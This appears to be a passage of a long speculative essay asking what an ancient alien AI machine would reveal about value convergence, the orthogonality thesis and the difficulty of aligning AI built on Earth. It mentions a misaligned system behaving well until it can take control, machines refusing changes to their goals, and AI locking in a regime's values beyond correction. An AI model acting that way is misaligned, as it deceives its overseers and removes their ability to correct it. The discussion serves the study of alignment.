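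Even a single government would find it very hard to stop everyone from expanding. In Hanson's scenario, the visitors have kept their rule against expansion for more than 100 million years, and he notes that one small group of rebels escaping unnoticed would have ended it. If the chance of a successful escape is the same every year, it must be below about one in 140 million for the rule to have a better than even chance of lasting 100 million years. A reader of *The Coming Cosmic Control Conflict* asked what kind of tyranny could manage this, given that thousands of people a year escape even from North Korea. An AI that never tired and whose goals never changed might enforce the rule better than human guards, so an AI enforcer is somewhat more plausible than a biological one.

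The machine's behaviour so far would be consistent with a ban on settling other stars but could hardly confirm it. People haven't yet tried to settle one, so an enforcer would have had no reason to act.

### Early, hidden or unusual

Perhaps no civilization has expanded across the galaxy because none has had time. Haqq-Misra and colleagues mention a hypothesis that conditions in the galaxy have only recently allowed technological civilizations to develop. Bostrom estimates that colonizing the galaxy at a hundredth of the speed of light might take 20 million years, so the makers of a million-year-old machine might still be expanding. If the machine were 100 million years old, lack of time would poorly explain why its own lineage hadn't spread, though other civilizations could still be young.

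Expanders might also be common but too far away to see yet. *If loud aliens explain human earliness, quiet aliens are also rare* (Hanson et al., 2021) estimates that "loud" civilizations, which expand fast and visibly alter what they reach, already control 40–50% of the volume of the universe. It infers this from how early humanity seems to have appeared, since species can arise independently only before expanders take the space. We wouldn't see the expanders because, as Scott Aaronson's *Once we can see them, it's too late* explains, a civilization spreading at nearly the speed of light arrives soon after the first light that reveals it. We also wouldn't be here to see any that had already reached Earth, so the simple limit on a × b is less secure than it looks.

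However, pessimists can use the same model to reach their conclusion by a different route. Hanson and colleagues calculate that we should expect even one other quiet civilization in our galaxy's whole history only if fewer than about one in 10,000 quiet civilizations go on to become loud. A machine built elsewhere in the galaxy would suggest that another quiet civilization had existed. But it could still be a lucky exception, or come from a panspermia sibling, in which case an average over many galaxies would be a poor guide to it.

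Our searches are also incomplete, and an ancient machine near Earth would prove that alien technology can go unnoticed for a very long time. Haqq-Misra and colleagues acknowledge that some civilizations might blend into their surroundings too well for astronomers to recognize them. But even if astronomers would have missed nine out of ten visible expanders, the limit on a × b would rise only tenfold. With a million technological civilizations, b would still have to be below about one in 100,000. If b were 10%, the searches would have to have missed about 100,000 expanding civilizations.

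Pessimists have a harder time answering the objection that the machine's makers may have been unusual. Because of observer selection, people would find a quiet machine whether quiet survivors were the rule or the exception. The case for a general barrier depends on there having been many other civilizations that ought to be visible, and we can't establish that from one machine. If there had been only ten, each with a one in ten chance of expanding, the chance that none did would be 35%, and ten unrelated accidents and choices could explain the silence. If there had been a million with the same chance, silence would be all but impossible, so a silent sky would imply that something was stopping nearly all of them.

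## The case that restraint would show advanced minds coming to share values

Civilizations might fail to expand because advanced minds come to agree that they should leave things alone, rather than because of a disaster. A machine that had spared Earth for a million years could be an example. But people who expect such agreement have different mechanisms in mind, and some of these would produce similar behaviour without similar values.

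Imagine that three people walk through an unattended shop and take nothing. Ana thinks theft is wrong. Ben has an understanding with his neighbours that none of them steals from the others. Carla has worked out that nothing on the shelves is worth carrying home. All three behave the same way, but Ben might start stealing if his neighbours moved away, and Carla might if the stock improved. An alien machine's restraint could likewise come from moral discovery, cooperation or shared calculation. Only moral discovery implies that minds end up with the same final goals, which is value convergence in the full sense.

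### Moral discovery

Some philosophers think that careful reasoning can discover moral facts that hold whatever anyone wants. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer defend such a view in *The Point of View of the Universe* (2014), whose title comes from the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick. Sidgwick thought that anyone who reflects clearly can see that one individual's good matters no more than another's, much as they can see that an axiom of arithmetic is true. If he was right, a mind with a very different body and history could presumably see it too.

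Derek Parfit gives a simpler example in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A man cares about his own pain in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to any pain he will feel on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache next Wednesday. He has no false beliefs about what Tuesday will be like, yet Parfit thinks his preference is irrational. If Parfit is right, some things are more worth wanting than others, and a mind that is good at finding other mistakes might also find mistakes in what it wants.

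Moral facts would not be enough to give alien machines the same goals. The machines would also have to discover them and then care about what they had discovered. A machine might learn that cruelty is wrong and file this away with the boiling point of methane. Philosophers in the tradition of Immanuel Kant, such as Christine Korsgaard, would answer that moral reasons bind any fully rational agent, so a machine that shrugged them off would be reasoning badly. Others, including Bernard Williams and Sharon Street, think an agent can reason perfectly well and remain unmoved. (The orthogonality thesis sides with them, at least about what is possible in principle.)

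If moral discovery works, machines built by unrelated makers should share at least some final goals. They should act on these goals even when doing so requires sacrifice, when nobody is watching, and when the beings affected are too weak to reward or punish them. If the moral facts require powerful machines to leave weaker life alone, Earth would be about as safe from such a machine as it could be.

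Street's main objection is that evolution shaped what humans care about, for instance by favouring parents who looked after their own children, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if the same pressures had also led us to moral facts that hold independently of us. An alien species with a different history would start from different convictions, and its philosophers might reason just as carefully and reach a different ethics. A machine has no evolutionary history, but it could easily pick up its makers' convictions during training.

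De Lazari-Radek and Singer reply that evolution explains why people put their own families first, but it doesn't explain well why anyone would believe that a stranger's good matters as much as their own. Acting on that belief would rarely help a creature leave more descendants. They think the belief is more likely to come from reason. If they are right, alien minds might also reach it.

But that reply makes the machine's restraint harder to explain. Smallpox killed roughly 300 million people in the twentieth century. A machine that cared equally about everyone's good let them die, even though it was powerful enough to help. Its behaviour would fit a morality of non-interference much better than the impartial concern that de Lazari-Radek and Singer defend.

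This uncertainty about what the shared morality would require weakens the evidence. In the earlier example, restraint had a 90% probability if advanced minds share values and 30% if they don't, so observing it raised a 10% belief in convergence to 25%. If a shared morality is instead as likely to require help as to forbid interference, and only 10% of machines with a duty to help would leave Earth alone, restraint has a 50% probability if minds converge. The likelihood ratio then falls from 3 to 5/3, and the belief rises only to about 16%.

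Believers in moral discovery can answer that a wise machine might expect stepping in to do more harm than good. Contact with a far more powerful society has ruined many human cultures, sometimes when the newcomers meant well. The machine might also respect the freedom of others to develop in their own way. These suggestions are reasonable, but someone who would treat both the machine's help and its failure to help as evidence of shared values can't give both full weight.

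### Cooperation between minds with different goals

Bostrom describes how advanced minds could come to share norms even if there are no moral facts. In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (2024), he considers a possible "cosmic host", the beings whose preferences and agreements prevail on the largest scale. They might be old civilizations or the AIs that succeeded them. He gives three reasons to think a host exists. A very large or infinite universe probably contains such beings somewhere. If civilizations run many simulations of minds like ours, we may well be living in one, and whoever runs it would belong to the host. Many religions also describe powerful beings who care how others behave.

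According to Bostrom, the host may want others to follow its norms even in places it doesn't control. He thinks humanity has prudential reasons, and perhaps moral ones, to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans in nearly every field) that respects these norms. His argument is compatible with moral realism, the view that there are moral facts, but doesn't require it. If every powerful civilization followed the same rules, those rules would affect everyone else much as moral facts would, whether or not such facts existed.

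A norm in this sense is a standard that several parties keep because each expects the others to keep it. If one party could easily impose the rule on everyone else, that would be domination. Humanity can't threaten an old alien machine or offer it much, so a norm between humans and the machine would poorly explain its restraint. A norm among powerful civilizations about how to treat weaker ones would explain it better. Similarly, in the Antarctic Treaty, governments that could harm each other agreed on how to treat the continent, and their agreement benefits the penguins there, which had no part in making it.

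Civilizations that met could negotiate such a treaty, but distance would make this slow, since a proposal to a neighbour 500 light years away would take a thousand years to get an answer. Each side might also be able to check the other's conduct only where their territories meet, so a promise to protect a planet deep inside one side's territory would be hard to verify. A powerful civilization might instead influence its neighbours by announcing its terms in advance, which in human history has often taken fewer resources than conquest.

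Agents might even cooperate without any contact. In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, yet both do better if neither betrays than if both do. If you play once against someone who reasons almost exactly as you do, your choice is evidence about theirs, because if your reasoning leads you to betray, theirs probably does too. *Evidential cooperation in large worlds* applies this idea to the whole universe. If the universe is large enough, it probably contains agents that reason like the machine and face similar choices, and the machine may treat its decision as evidence about what they do.

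Suppose that sparing a planet costs the machine c, and that it would gain b if a distant counterpart spared something the machine cares about. Let r be the difference between the chance that the counterpart cooperates if the machine does and the chance that it cooperates if the machine doesn't. The machine has reason to cooperate if

r × b > c.

If c is 1 and b is 5, the machine should spare the planet when r is 0.3, because the expected gain of 1.5 exceeds c, but take it when r is 0.1, because the expected gain is only 0.5. An agent that counts only what its choice *causes* would take the planet in both cases, because nothing it does can affect a counterpart it will never meet. The mechanism therefore requires machines that reason alike and accept correlation as a reason to act.

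Either kind of cooperation can change a machine's behavior without changing its values. The crater-counting machine from the first section would still want only its count, and the music machine only its music, but both might follow a rule against disturbing inhabited planets because other agents value those planets. We should expect such machines to behave alike in matters that affect other powerful agents and to differ in everything else. Their restraint could end if they stopped believing those agents existed.

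In *Base Camp for Mt. Ethics* (2022), Bostrom treats morality as a coordination technology that people use to make plans together by giving each other reasons. Someone who accepts that could say that machines following the same rules share a morality. The machines would still have different final goals, and a machine that keeps a rule because of a bargain is less reassuring than one that cares about the beings the rule protects.

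The main objection is that alien minds may be too different to cooperate in this way. Machines with unrelated makers might not recognize each other's offers, and the correlation between their decisions might be close to zero. Bostrom replies that very different civilizations could still end up with similar institutions if only a few ways of governing last for millions of years. Any civilization that relies on AI advisers also needs to inspect them, correct them and trust them in new situations, and advisers that meet these requirements might recommend similar policies. But this pressure towards agreement would be weak if the civilizations developed their AIs under very different conditions.

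### What the cosmic host argument assumes

In 2026, one researcher arranged the assumptions behind Bostrom's idea into five steps, each depending on those before it. First, alien minds must be rational in some useful sense. Second, advanced civilizations must exist elsewhere, and at least some must be able to coordinate on a very large scale. Third, they must have stable preferences about how the universe as a whole should go. Fourth, some of those preferences must bind us morally or at least be prudent for us to follow. Fifth, a superintelligence must be able to discover those preferences. If each step had a 70% chance of holding, assuming the earlier steps held, the chance that all five held would be about 17%.

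An alien machine would show that advanced technology had arisen elsewhere at least once, and its long stability would suggest that its preferences were stable too. It would be much weaker evidence for the other assumptions. The researcher thinks rationality is an especially doubtful starting assumption. Many animals do well with simple rules that fit their surroundings, and these sometimes work better than elaborate reasoning. A species could be very well adapted to its world without having anything like our idea of a fair agreement. The astronomer Charles Lineweaver argues that evolution doesn't tend to produce human-like intelligence, and that dolphins and octopuses haven't built radio telescopes because they don't need them.

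Advanced civilizations might also not want to influence anyone. Anders Sandberg, Stuart Armstrong and Milan Ćirković suggest that some may be dormant, waiting billions of years for a colder universe in which they can compute more efficiently. In John Smart's "transcension hypothesis", they turn inward, towards ever denser and more efficient computing. Smart argues that they would value civilizations that had developed differently from their own, and would keep quiet because a message might make those civilizations more alike. They would leave Earth alone without being party to any agreement. If civilizations like these greatly outnumbered the members of the host, there would be less reason to treat the host's preferences as norms for everyone.

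It's also unclear how a superintelligence would learn what the norms are. Reasoning alone may not reveal whether the host exists, let alone what it wants, so the AI might need evidence from telescopes like everyone else. The researcher proposes a short list of norms that cooperative minds might share:

- keep an accurate picture of the world
- give some weight to every being that has moral standing
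- treat extreme suffering as the first priority
- cooperate with other agents in proportion to how closely their choices are linked
- avoid steps that can't be reversed

Even if every advanced mind accepted these five norms, they wouldn't clearly require a machine to leave Earth alone. Avoiding irreversible steps favours restraint, but the priority on extreme suffering could favour intervention. Two machines might therefore share all five norms but weigh them differently, and treat Earth in opposite ways.

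### Shared calculation

The astrophysicist Sergey Popov argued in a May 2026 article that a machine might leave the galaxy mostly alone because expansion isn't worth the trouble. He expects advanced civilizations to become too complex for their biological members to manage, so that AI takes part in more and more major decisions. If the desire for a galactic empire comes mainly from prestige and romance, a rational AI will have little reason to build one.

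This could explain silence across the galaxy only if AI ends up in charge nearly everywhere. *Artificial versus Biological Intelligence in the Cosmos* (De Visscher, 2020) offers some support for that. Its simulations use the Drake equation, which multiplies factors such as the rate of star formation and the lifetime of civilizations to estimate the number of detectable civilizations. With values drawn at random from wide ranges, AI was the dominant detectable intelligence in the Milky Way in 48% of runs, biological intelligence was dominant in 16%, and 36% had neither. However, De Visscher counted AI as dominant whenever a run produced more than one detectable AI, even if biological civilizations were more numerous. The runs also assumed that life starts fairly easily. When De Visscher made the origin of life much harder, about 95% of runs had neither, although AI was still dominant more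 often than biological intelligence (3.5% against 1.5%).

De Visscher also predicts that an alien AI would ignore biological minds or study them. Either behavior would explain why a machine had left us alone. But two machines could both ignore humanity without sharing other values.

Ivliev (2026), in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, agrees with Popov that a rational AI would have no use for prestige, but argues that it would expand anyway. The argument depends on a threshold called autonomous AI-cosmoindustry, which a civilization reaches when AI can maintain and extend its industry beyond the home planet. This requires AI that can plan over long periods without supervision, and robots that can build and repair things. The civilization must also be able to use local materials such as ice and metal, make critical components away from home, keep computers running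 for centuries, and launch probes with a reasonable chance of reaching nearby stars. Ivliev guesses that humanity is 50 to 200 years from the threshold.

Beyond it, small probes are cheap. A 10 kg probe travelling at 1% of the speed of light has a kinetic energy of

½mv² = ½ × 10 × (3 × 10^6)² = 4.5 × 10^13 joules,

or 12.5 gigawatt-hours. Humanity currently uses that much energy in a little over two seconds. Ivliev imagines a civilization sending one probe to each of about 10,000 star systems within 100 light years, which at the same energy per probe would take about six hours of humanity's energy use. The real cost would be higher, because kinetic energy leaves out building the probes, losses during launch and slowing down on arrival. But even at a thousand times the cost, the whole program would take less than a year of the energy humanity uses now.

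The AI would send these probes mainly as insurance. Let V be the value that a civilization places on its survival and its knowledge, p the chance per billion years of a disaster that would destroy a civilization confined to one place, and c the cost of the probes. Ivliev argues that sending them is rational if pV > c, a condition easily met when c is so small. The probes could carry scientific knowledge, genomes and manufacturing instructions, and observe planets with life. To limit the risks, the AI would restrict copying, keep the probes dormant for long periods and prevent them from disturbing biospheres.

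An old alien machine in the Solar System would therefore surprise Popov and Ivliev for different reasons. Popov's argument suggests that rational AIs mostly stay at home, although it doesn't clearly exclude a small scientific probe. Ivliev expects quiet probes from any old civilization that passed the threshold within reach of us, and concludes from their apparent absence that there was probably no such civilization. Finding such a machine would refute that conclusion but support Ivliev's view of how these machines behave.

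Neither argument predicts shared final goals. Ivliev even suggests that rational AI may sharpen the differences between civilizations' values, and the argument requires only that some civilizations care enough about survival, knowledge or life elsewhere to send probes. If machines with many different goals would all be quiet, one machine's quietness is little evidence that advanced minds share values.

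The main objection to explaining restraint by shared calculation is that even machines that calculate perfectly can reach different answers if their goals differ. A machine that wants to preserve its makers' knowledge soon has enough backups, which gives it a reason to stop expanding. If each site has an independent 10% chance of being destroyed by a disaster, six sites leave only a one in a million chance of losing everything, and a seventh hardly helps. A machine that wants as much computation as possible has no such reason to stop, because it gains about as much from its thousandth star system as from its first.

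Martin Rees and Mario Livio suggested in 2024 that AI might not expand because it might not be subject to the laws of evolution. *We take it for granted that evolution supports expansion*, a LessWrong post, raises a related objection that an AI aggressive enough to kill its makers would be unlikely to lose all interest in expansion afterwards. Popov's version avoids this particular problem, since his civilizations hand their decisions to AI and don't have to die.

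Ivliev answers the broader objection by arguing that uncontrolled growth is dangerous even for a machine with ambitious goals, because distant copies could malfunction or escape its control. The condition pV > c omits this danger. If a backup program prevents a disaster with probability p but causes an equally bad one with probability q, it is worthwhile only if (p − q)V > c. When c is close to zero, the decision depends almost entirely on which of these two small probabilities is larger. The limits on copying that Ivliev proposes would keep q low, but two careful machines could still estimate p and q differently, so one might send probes while the other sent none.

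Some philosophers also doubt that most goals would push a machine to take everything it could. J. Dmitri Gallow (2024) considered agents with randomly chosen preferences and found only modest tendencies, such as a preference for keeping future choices open. Nathaniel Sharadin (2025) argues that there may be no reason to acquire resources that applies whatever an agent's goal is. If they are right, restraint is less surprising than instrumental convergence makes it seem, so it is weaker evidence for all three mechanisms.

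### Testing language models for shared norms

The researcher who set out the cosmic host ladder has also run early tests on language models. If a superintelligence would come to recognize cosmic norms, current models might already show some tendency towards them, or might do so when asked to take the host seriously.

The main test began with a constitution, a written set of principles for an AI to follow, modelled on one Anthropic used in 2022. AI delegates proposed amendments to it clause by clause. They represented Kantian ethics, welfare consequentialism, contractualism, virtue ethics, a Japanese school of Buddhism, and cooperation without contact between agents that reason alike. Another model merged their amendments into two versions, one assuming a 10% chance that the cosmic host and its norms exist and the other a 90% chance. The researcher then gave the constitutions to several models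 and asked them to respond to 30 moral dilemmas, which language models had helped write using material from science fiction, fantasy and indigenous stories. Each dilemma had answers that favoured human welfare, the reduction of suffering or the host's preferences.

OpenAI's GPT-5.1 generally chose to reduce suffering, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 strongly favoured human welfare. Google's Gemini 3 Pro was the easiest to steer, and it sided with the host more often under the 90% constitution. Behaviour changed most under the version that relied explicitly on evidential cooperation.

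In a separate test, two copies of the same model discussed Bostrom's paper for about 20 rounds. Claude 3 Opus drifted into the kind of blissful exchange that some models fall into when they talk to themselves, then noticed and returned to the analysis. Claude Opus 4 and the other models didn't drift. Some models objected that talk of a cosmic host could hide political questions about what humanity wants from superintelligence. The researcher considers all these results preliminary.

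If the models had agreed, it would have been weak evidence for convergence, because they learned from much of the same human writing. Their training text may have included the same philosophers, and probably the same science fiction that the dilemmas drew on. Under the earlier formula for correlated cases, three models whose answers have a correlation of 0.9 provide about as much information as 1.07 independent ones.

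The models' disagreement is more informative because the similar text they were trained on can't explain it. Later training probably can, as each company rewards somewhat different behaviour. So at these models' level of capability, training on similar text doesn't guarantee the same priorities. Believers in moral discovery can fairly reply that the models are far too weak to test their view, since disagreement among weak reasoners doesn't show that a question has no right answer.

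Gemini's changes to its answers are harder to interpret. The model may only have been following a document's instructions, without discovering anything. But a good reasoner who learned that a cosmic host very probably existed should also give more weight to the host's preferences. The researcher could test between these explanations by giving Gemini an equally forceful constitution built around an arbitrary norm, such as keeping all moons free of dust, and seeing whether it followed that one as readily.

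Repeating the dilemmas with successive generations of models would be more useful, because it would show whether their answers become more alike as the models become more capable. Even then, companies might be copying each other's training methods, and all the models would still have learned from human writing. An alien machine would be a much more independent case, at least if its values had settled before it began listening to human broadcasts.

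## The case that it would say little about AI built on Earth

Sceptics argue that the machine's independence from Earth would also make it a poor guide to the AI that people are building, since we wouldn't know how its makers built it or what they wanted from it. They can accept that the machine is stable and has done no harm, and still doubt that either fact shows much about what companies on Earth will get when they train a system more capable than people.

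Sceptics often cite the orthogonality thesis, but so do people who are nearly certain that AI will go badly. The two groups tend to mean different things by it.

### Three claims that share a name

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) describes intelligence and final goals as "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary", meaning that a possible agent could sit almost anywhere on one axis whatever its position on the other. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and working out how to achieve goals. He allows a few exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent system with a strong desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

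The orthogonality thesis could be true even if there are moral facts. Suppose that every fully rational agent would understand those facts, and that anyone who understood them would have to act on them. Bostrom points out that a machine might still be very good at planning while lacking some other faculty that full rationality requires. For instance, Parfit's imagined man who ignores pain on future Tuesdays could be an excellent planner. So a superintelligence that only wanted to count craters would be possible even if believers in moral discovery were right about ethics.

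The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Orthogonality Thesis*, separates a weak form of the thesis from a strong one. He imagines aliens who offer us a million dollars for every paperclip we make. We would have no special trouble working out how to make a lot of paperclips. According to the weak form, some possible mind would do the same work without pay, because paperclips are what it wants. The strong form adds that such a mind need not be twisted or handicapped, and could be at least as good at the job as someone doing it for money. (No mind could make the number of apples on a table both even and odd, but that is the fault of the goal.)

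Neither form of the thesis covers how often such minds occur. The thesis is a *possibility claim*, like saying that a car with any engine could in principle be any colour. It is separate from two other claims. The *no-correlation claim* is that, in practice, you can infer almost nothing about an agent's goals from how intelligent it is, just as colour and engine size might be unrelated among the cars on the road. The *bad-methods claim* is that the way people on Earth build AI will give it goals we would regret, which is like claiming that a particular workshop will botch your paint.

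*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people slide from the orthogonality thesis, a claim about what is possible, to much stronger claims without noticing. In an informal poll on what the thesis implies, 14 of 16 respondents chose the answer that intelligence and goals have no relationship or an extremely weak one. With different wording, 10 of 13 chose answers about theoretical possibility. These samples are tiny, but they suggest that the name misleads some people. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) is more careful. It uses the thesis as one premise in an argument that capable AI could be catastrophic, and the premise is only that training a very capable system doesn't *guarantee* that it will care about human welfare.

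Two papers give reasons to doubt the no-correlation claim. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* suggests that a mind may be unable to model social behaviour well without some genuine sense of social responsibility. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) goes further and calls an absolute separation of intelligence from values highly unrealistic. Perception, learning and reasoning evolved to keep organisms alive, so what an organism learns depends on what it needs. A frog, for example, is very good at noticing small moving things because it eats flies.

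This argument applies better to the machine's makers than to the machine. Bostrom agrees that evolved aliens would probably care about food, injury and offspring, and that social ones might resent free-riders. He thinks an artificial mind need not care about any of these things for their own sake, though the machine could still have picked up some of these concerns from its makers.

### One strange machine and many benign ones

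If the alien machine turned out to be a superintelligence whose only final goal was to count craters, its existence would confirm the possibility claim, at least for that goal. If it had run for a million years with no sign that the goal made it less capable, it would also support the strong form.

No number of benign machines (ones that do no harm to others) could refute the possibility claim, because it requires only that at least one possible design combines great intelligence with a strange goal, even if no one ever builds it. Yudkowsky illustrates the number of possible designs by imagining every mind that a million bits could describe. There are 2^1,000,000 of them, a number with about 301,000 digits, so even a billion benign machines would be a negligible sample. A law that ties intelligence to some motive, just as a law ties mass to gravity, could refute the claim, and *A tale of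 2.5 orthogonality theses* notes that researchers might one day find one. A long run of benign machines would be a good reason to look for such a law.

The no-correlation claim is easier to test because it concerns what minds are usually like. People who hold it often add that benign goals are a tiny fraction of all possible goals, so a superintelligence would almost never have them. Finding many benign machines that originated independently would be very hard to reconcile with that prediction.

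Some rough guesses show how hard. In a debate with the programmer George Hotz, Yudkowsky gave unknown aliens something like a 5% chance of being nice. Someone who commented on the debate gave them at least a 50% chance of being as morally wise as the wisest humans. Suppose we treat 5% and 50% as rival estimates of the share of advanced machines that are benign. Finding one benign machine would then favour the higher estimate by 10 to 1. Finding ten from unrelated makers, and no hostile ones, would favour it by ten billion to 1. (Survivorship and observer selection would reduce both figures.)

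Even ten benign machines wouldn't show that intelligence had made them benign. Perhaps makers everywhere want safe machines and work hard to build them, which is the first reason *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* lists for a correlation between intelligence and benign goals. To find out, people would have to compare machines of different ability. If the least capable were as benign as the most capable, the makers' work would probably be the reason.

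The discovery would hardly change the probability that the bad-methods claim is true. A machine that aliens built in some unknown way is about equally likely to be benign whether our methods are good or bad. The likelihood ratio is therefore close to 1, and even ten such machines would add little evidence.

### What stability would show

A million years of unchanged behaviour would be strong evidence that a machine can keep its goals for a very long time. It would not show that makers can choose those goals, because a goal they gave the machine by mistake could last as long as one they intended.

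An agent is more likely to achieve its present final goals if it still has them later, so any agent with a long-term goal has a reason to protect it. Bostrom calls this *goal-content integrity*. In Yudkowsky's example, Gandhi would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he expects that taking it would lead to murders. By the same reasoning, the crater-counter would refuse to become kind, because a kind machine would count fewer craters. The motive to preserve a goal is just as strong if the goal was a mistake.

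Bostrom also describes cases in which an agent would change its own final goals. It might adopt promise-keeping as a final goal so that others could trust it in a bargain, or change its goals because it already wants to become more compassionate. It might also delete part of a goal that is unlikely ever to matter enough to justify storing it. If a very old machine's makers died out 900,000 years ago, it might for this last reason have dropped every instruction about how to treat them, and its behaviour since then would look stable.

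Wanting to keep a goal is different from being able to. The storage part is fairly easy. Suppose a machine keeps its goals in a file of a million bits, and each stored bit has a one in a million chance per year of flipping. With a single copy, most of the file's bits would flip at least once in a million years. With three copies, the machine can compare them every year and restore each bit to the majority value, which leaves about three uncorrected errors in a million years. With five copies, the chance of even one error falls to about one in 100,000. (This assumes that the copies fail independently, so they would have to be far enough apart that one accident couldn't damage several.)

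But the calculation applies only if the goals are stored in a separate file. If they are mixed up with everything else the machine knows, as they seem to be in today's neural networks, learning something new could change them. *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution* (2024) treats this as an important and difficult design problem. A system that rewrites itself should keep its goals steady, or let them change only gradually, without losing its ability to improve. According to the paper, unchangeable guardrails are unlikely to work in a system that interacts freely with people and other AIs. It proposes instead to build goals about managing goals into the way the system thinks. An alien machine would show that some solution exists if it had gone on learning for a million years, but it would show much less if it had run the same fixed program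 throughout.

Stable goals needn't be good, even if someone chose them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) considers how AI could lock in a regime's values. Human supporters can lose faith in a ruler, but a regime could much more easily ensure that AI supporters stayed loyal forever. People could also use AI to make irrevocable commitments, such as a promise to retaliate against an attack even if doing so hurts them too. An ancient machine might therefore still be obeying a tyrant, or carrying out a threat its makers later regretted.

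Long-term stability might even be slight evidence against alignment. People change their minds about what they value, and a machine that served living makers faithfully would presumably change with them. If the alien machine had behaved identically for a million years, its makers may have kept the same values all that time or lost the ability to correct it.

### Would alien success carry over to us?

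Even if the makers did choose the machine's goals, and chose well, humanity could still fail to do the same. In 2022 Nate Soares, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, guessed that about a third of technologically advanced alien species accidentally destroy themselves with misaligned AI. He thinks the alignment problem is "hard but not that hard", and that a fair number of species would be smarter, more coherent or better coordinated than humans when they reached our level of technology. A hive-mind species, for example, would have no rivals at home and so no need to rush.

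Soares is much more pessimistic about humanity than about aliens. Joe Carlsmith, an analyst at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, had estimated at least a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Soares calls that figure much too low and puts the chance at more than 77%. He gives an 85% chance that sufficiently capable AI arrives by 2070, a 95% chance that alignment would then be difficult in roughly the way Carlsmith describes, and a 95% chance of catastrophe if people deploy misaligned systems that seek power. Once such AI arrives, he puts the chance of catastrophe at about 90%, compared with one in three for aliens.

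Soares attributes the risk of misaligned AI to how humanity is building it. Developers are racing each other, they don't understand how their systems reason, and he sees no plan for producing good ones. He also thinks our training methods are less likely than evolution to produce anything like kindness. Evolution favours whatever survives and spreads, which in humans led to some concern for people outside the family. Developers instead reward a system for doing well at tasks they have chosen, and he expects the resulting goals to overlap very little with ours. He would therefore rather see a random alien species shape the future than a misaligned AI from Earth.

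On Soares's figures, finding an aligned alien machine would be unsurprising and only slightly reassuring. People who think humanity more closely resembles other civilizations might take more from it. Suppose someone gives a 20% chance that our prospects match those of the average civilization, and an 80% chance that they depend on our own methods, which she thinks succeed 10% of the time. In the most favourable case considered earlier, where only one civilization had tried, finding a survivor raised the estimate for civilizations in general from 1/2 to 2/3. That would raise her estimate for humanity only from 18% to about 21%.

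Soares stresses that his figures are off the cuff and admits he doesn't have much of an argument that most aliens succeed. His contrast between them and us is also open to challenge, because evolution involves competition wherever it happens, so many alien makers probably had rivals and reasons to hurry. We are the only technological species we know of, so we can't tell whether we are unusually reckless or about average. If we are average, alien successes should count for more than he suggests.

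The makers might also have taken an easier route by copying one of their own brains. Bostrom notes that an AI made by copying a brain in detail might inherit the motives of the original. The makers may then never have had to give a newly trained mind its values, which is the problem that AI companies face now. We would learn something about copying brains from their success, but very little about training language models.

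### The evidence already on Earth

Existing AI systems provide much more direct evidence about our methods. In the 2026 tests of language models on moral dilemmas, documents written in ordinary language could steer Gemini 3 Pro. This is encouraging because it gives developers at least one easy way to influence a model's priorities. Worryingly, the same documents had less influence on the other models. If developers can't predict how strongly written principles will influence a model, they can't safely rely on them for a machine they would be unable to correct.

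A model that anyone can redirect with a document is easy to misuse, and one that resists may be keeping values its developers deliberately gave it. The tests also covered only hypothetical choices, and the models might act differently if they had real power.

Anyone who counts a chatbot's failure as evidence that alignment is hard should also count successes as evidence that it is easy. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which sometimes called itself Sydney, behaved so strangely that many people became more worried about alignment. If 20% of chatbot releases would go wrong in this way when alignment is hard, and 5% when it is easy, one bad release favours "hard" by 4 to 1. Each release that goes well favours "easy" by 95 to 80, so about eight good ones would cancel the bad one. However, the releases aren't independent, because companies copy each other's methods. A capable misaligned system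 might also behave well until it had a chance to take control, so good behaviour may be weaker evidence than this calculation assumes.

Optimists can argue that methods that work on today's models may fail on a machine far more capable than its makers, and that the alien machine would be our only example at that level. Sceptics have to concede this, but they could not judge whether the makers' methods would work here without knowing what those methods were.

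### What researchers could learn by examining it

An existence proof can guide research even when nobody knows how the thing works. Birds showed that something heavier than air could fly. An alien machine with stable goals could similarly show that one part of alignment is possible: a mind can keep learning for a very long time without losing its goals. Suppose researchers think there is a 30% chance that this is impossible. A project that would succeed half the time if it is possible has a 35% chance of success before the discovery and a 50% chance after it, which might be enough to get it funded.

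Birds also show the limits of an existence proof. Many inventors built machines with flapping wings, without success. The Wright brothers learned more from a detail of bird flight, the way birds twist their wings to keep their balance. Researchers would likewise learn much more if they could examine the inside of the alien machine or read its makers' notes than from knowing that it exists.

*How useful would alien alignment research be?* (Hobson, 2025) asks readers to imagine that aliens with values very different from ours are about to switch on a superintelligence that will be friendly to them, and that we can see all their source code and research notes. One reader replied that we could then solve the technical problem of alignment fairly easily, because much of it lies in building a superintelligence that can be aimed at any goal. If the aliens had solved that, the reader argued, we could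 use their method with a goal of our own.

How easily we could change the machine's goal would depend on how the aliens had specified it. If they had written out their own values, copying their program would give us a machine that pursued alien values. But they might have told the machine to find out what its makers value and act on that, or designed it to accept correction from them. Either approach could work for other makers too. Another reader thought that if the aliens had defined the goal as the considered values of whichever species built the machine, even a copy we didn't understand would very probably turn out well for us.

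That reader also saw that a blind copy could fail if the machine's way of learning its makers' values depended on conditions on their planet. Perhaps the makers gave off a scent that revealed whether they sincerely approved of something, and the machine learned from that. On Earth it would have to rely on what people say and do, and people sometimes lie or don't know what they want. Hobson wanted to know whether adapting the alien code would take five minutes or ten years. The time needed could matter a great deal, because the same notes would probably explain how to build a superintelligence, and anyone in a hurry could start building one before the adaptation was finished.

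## Whether misaligned AI could be the Great Filter

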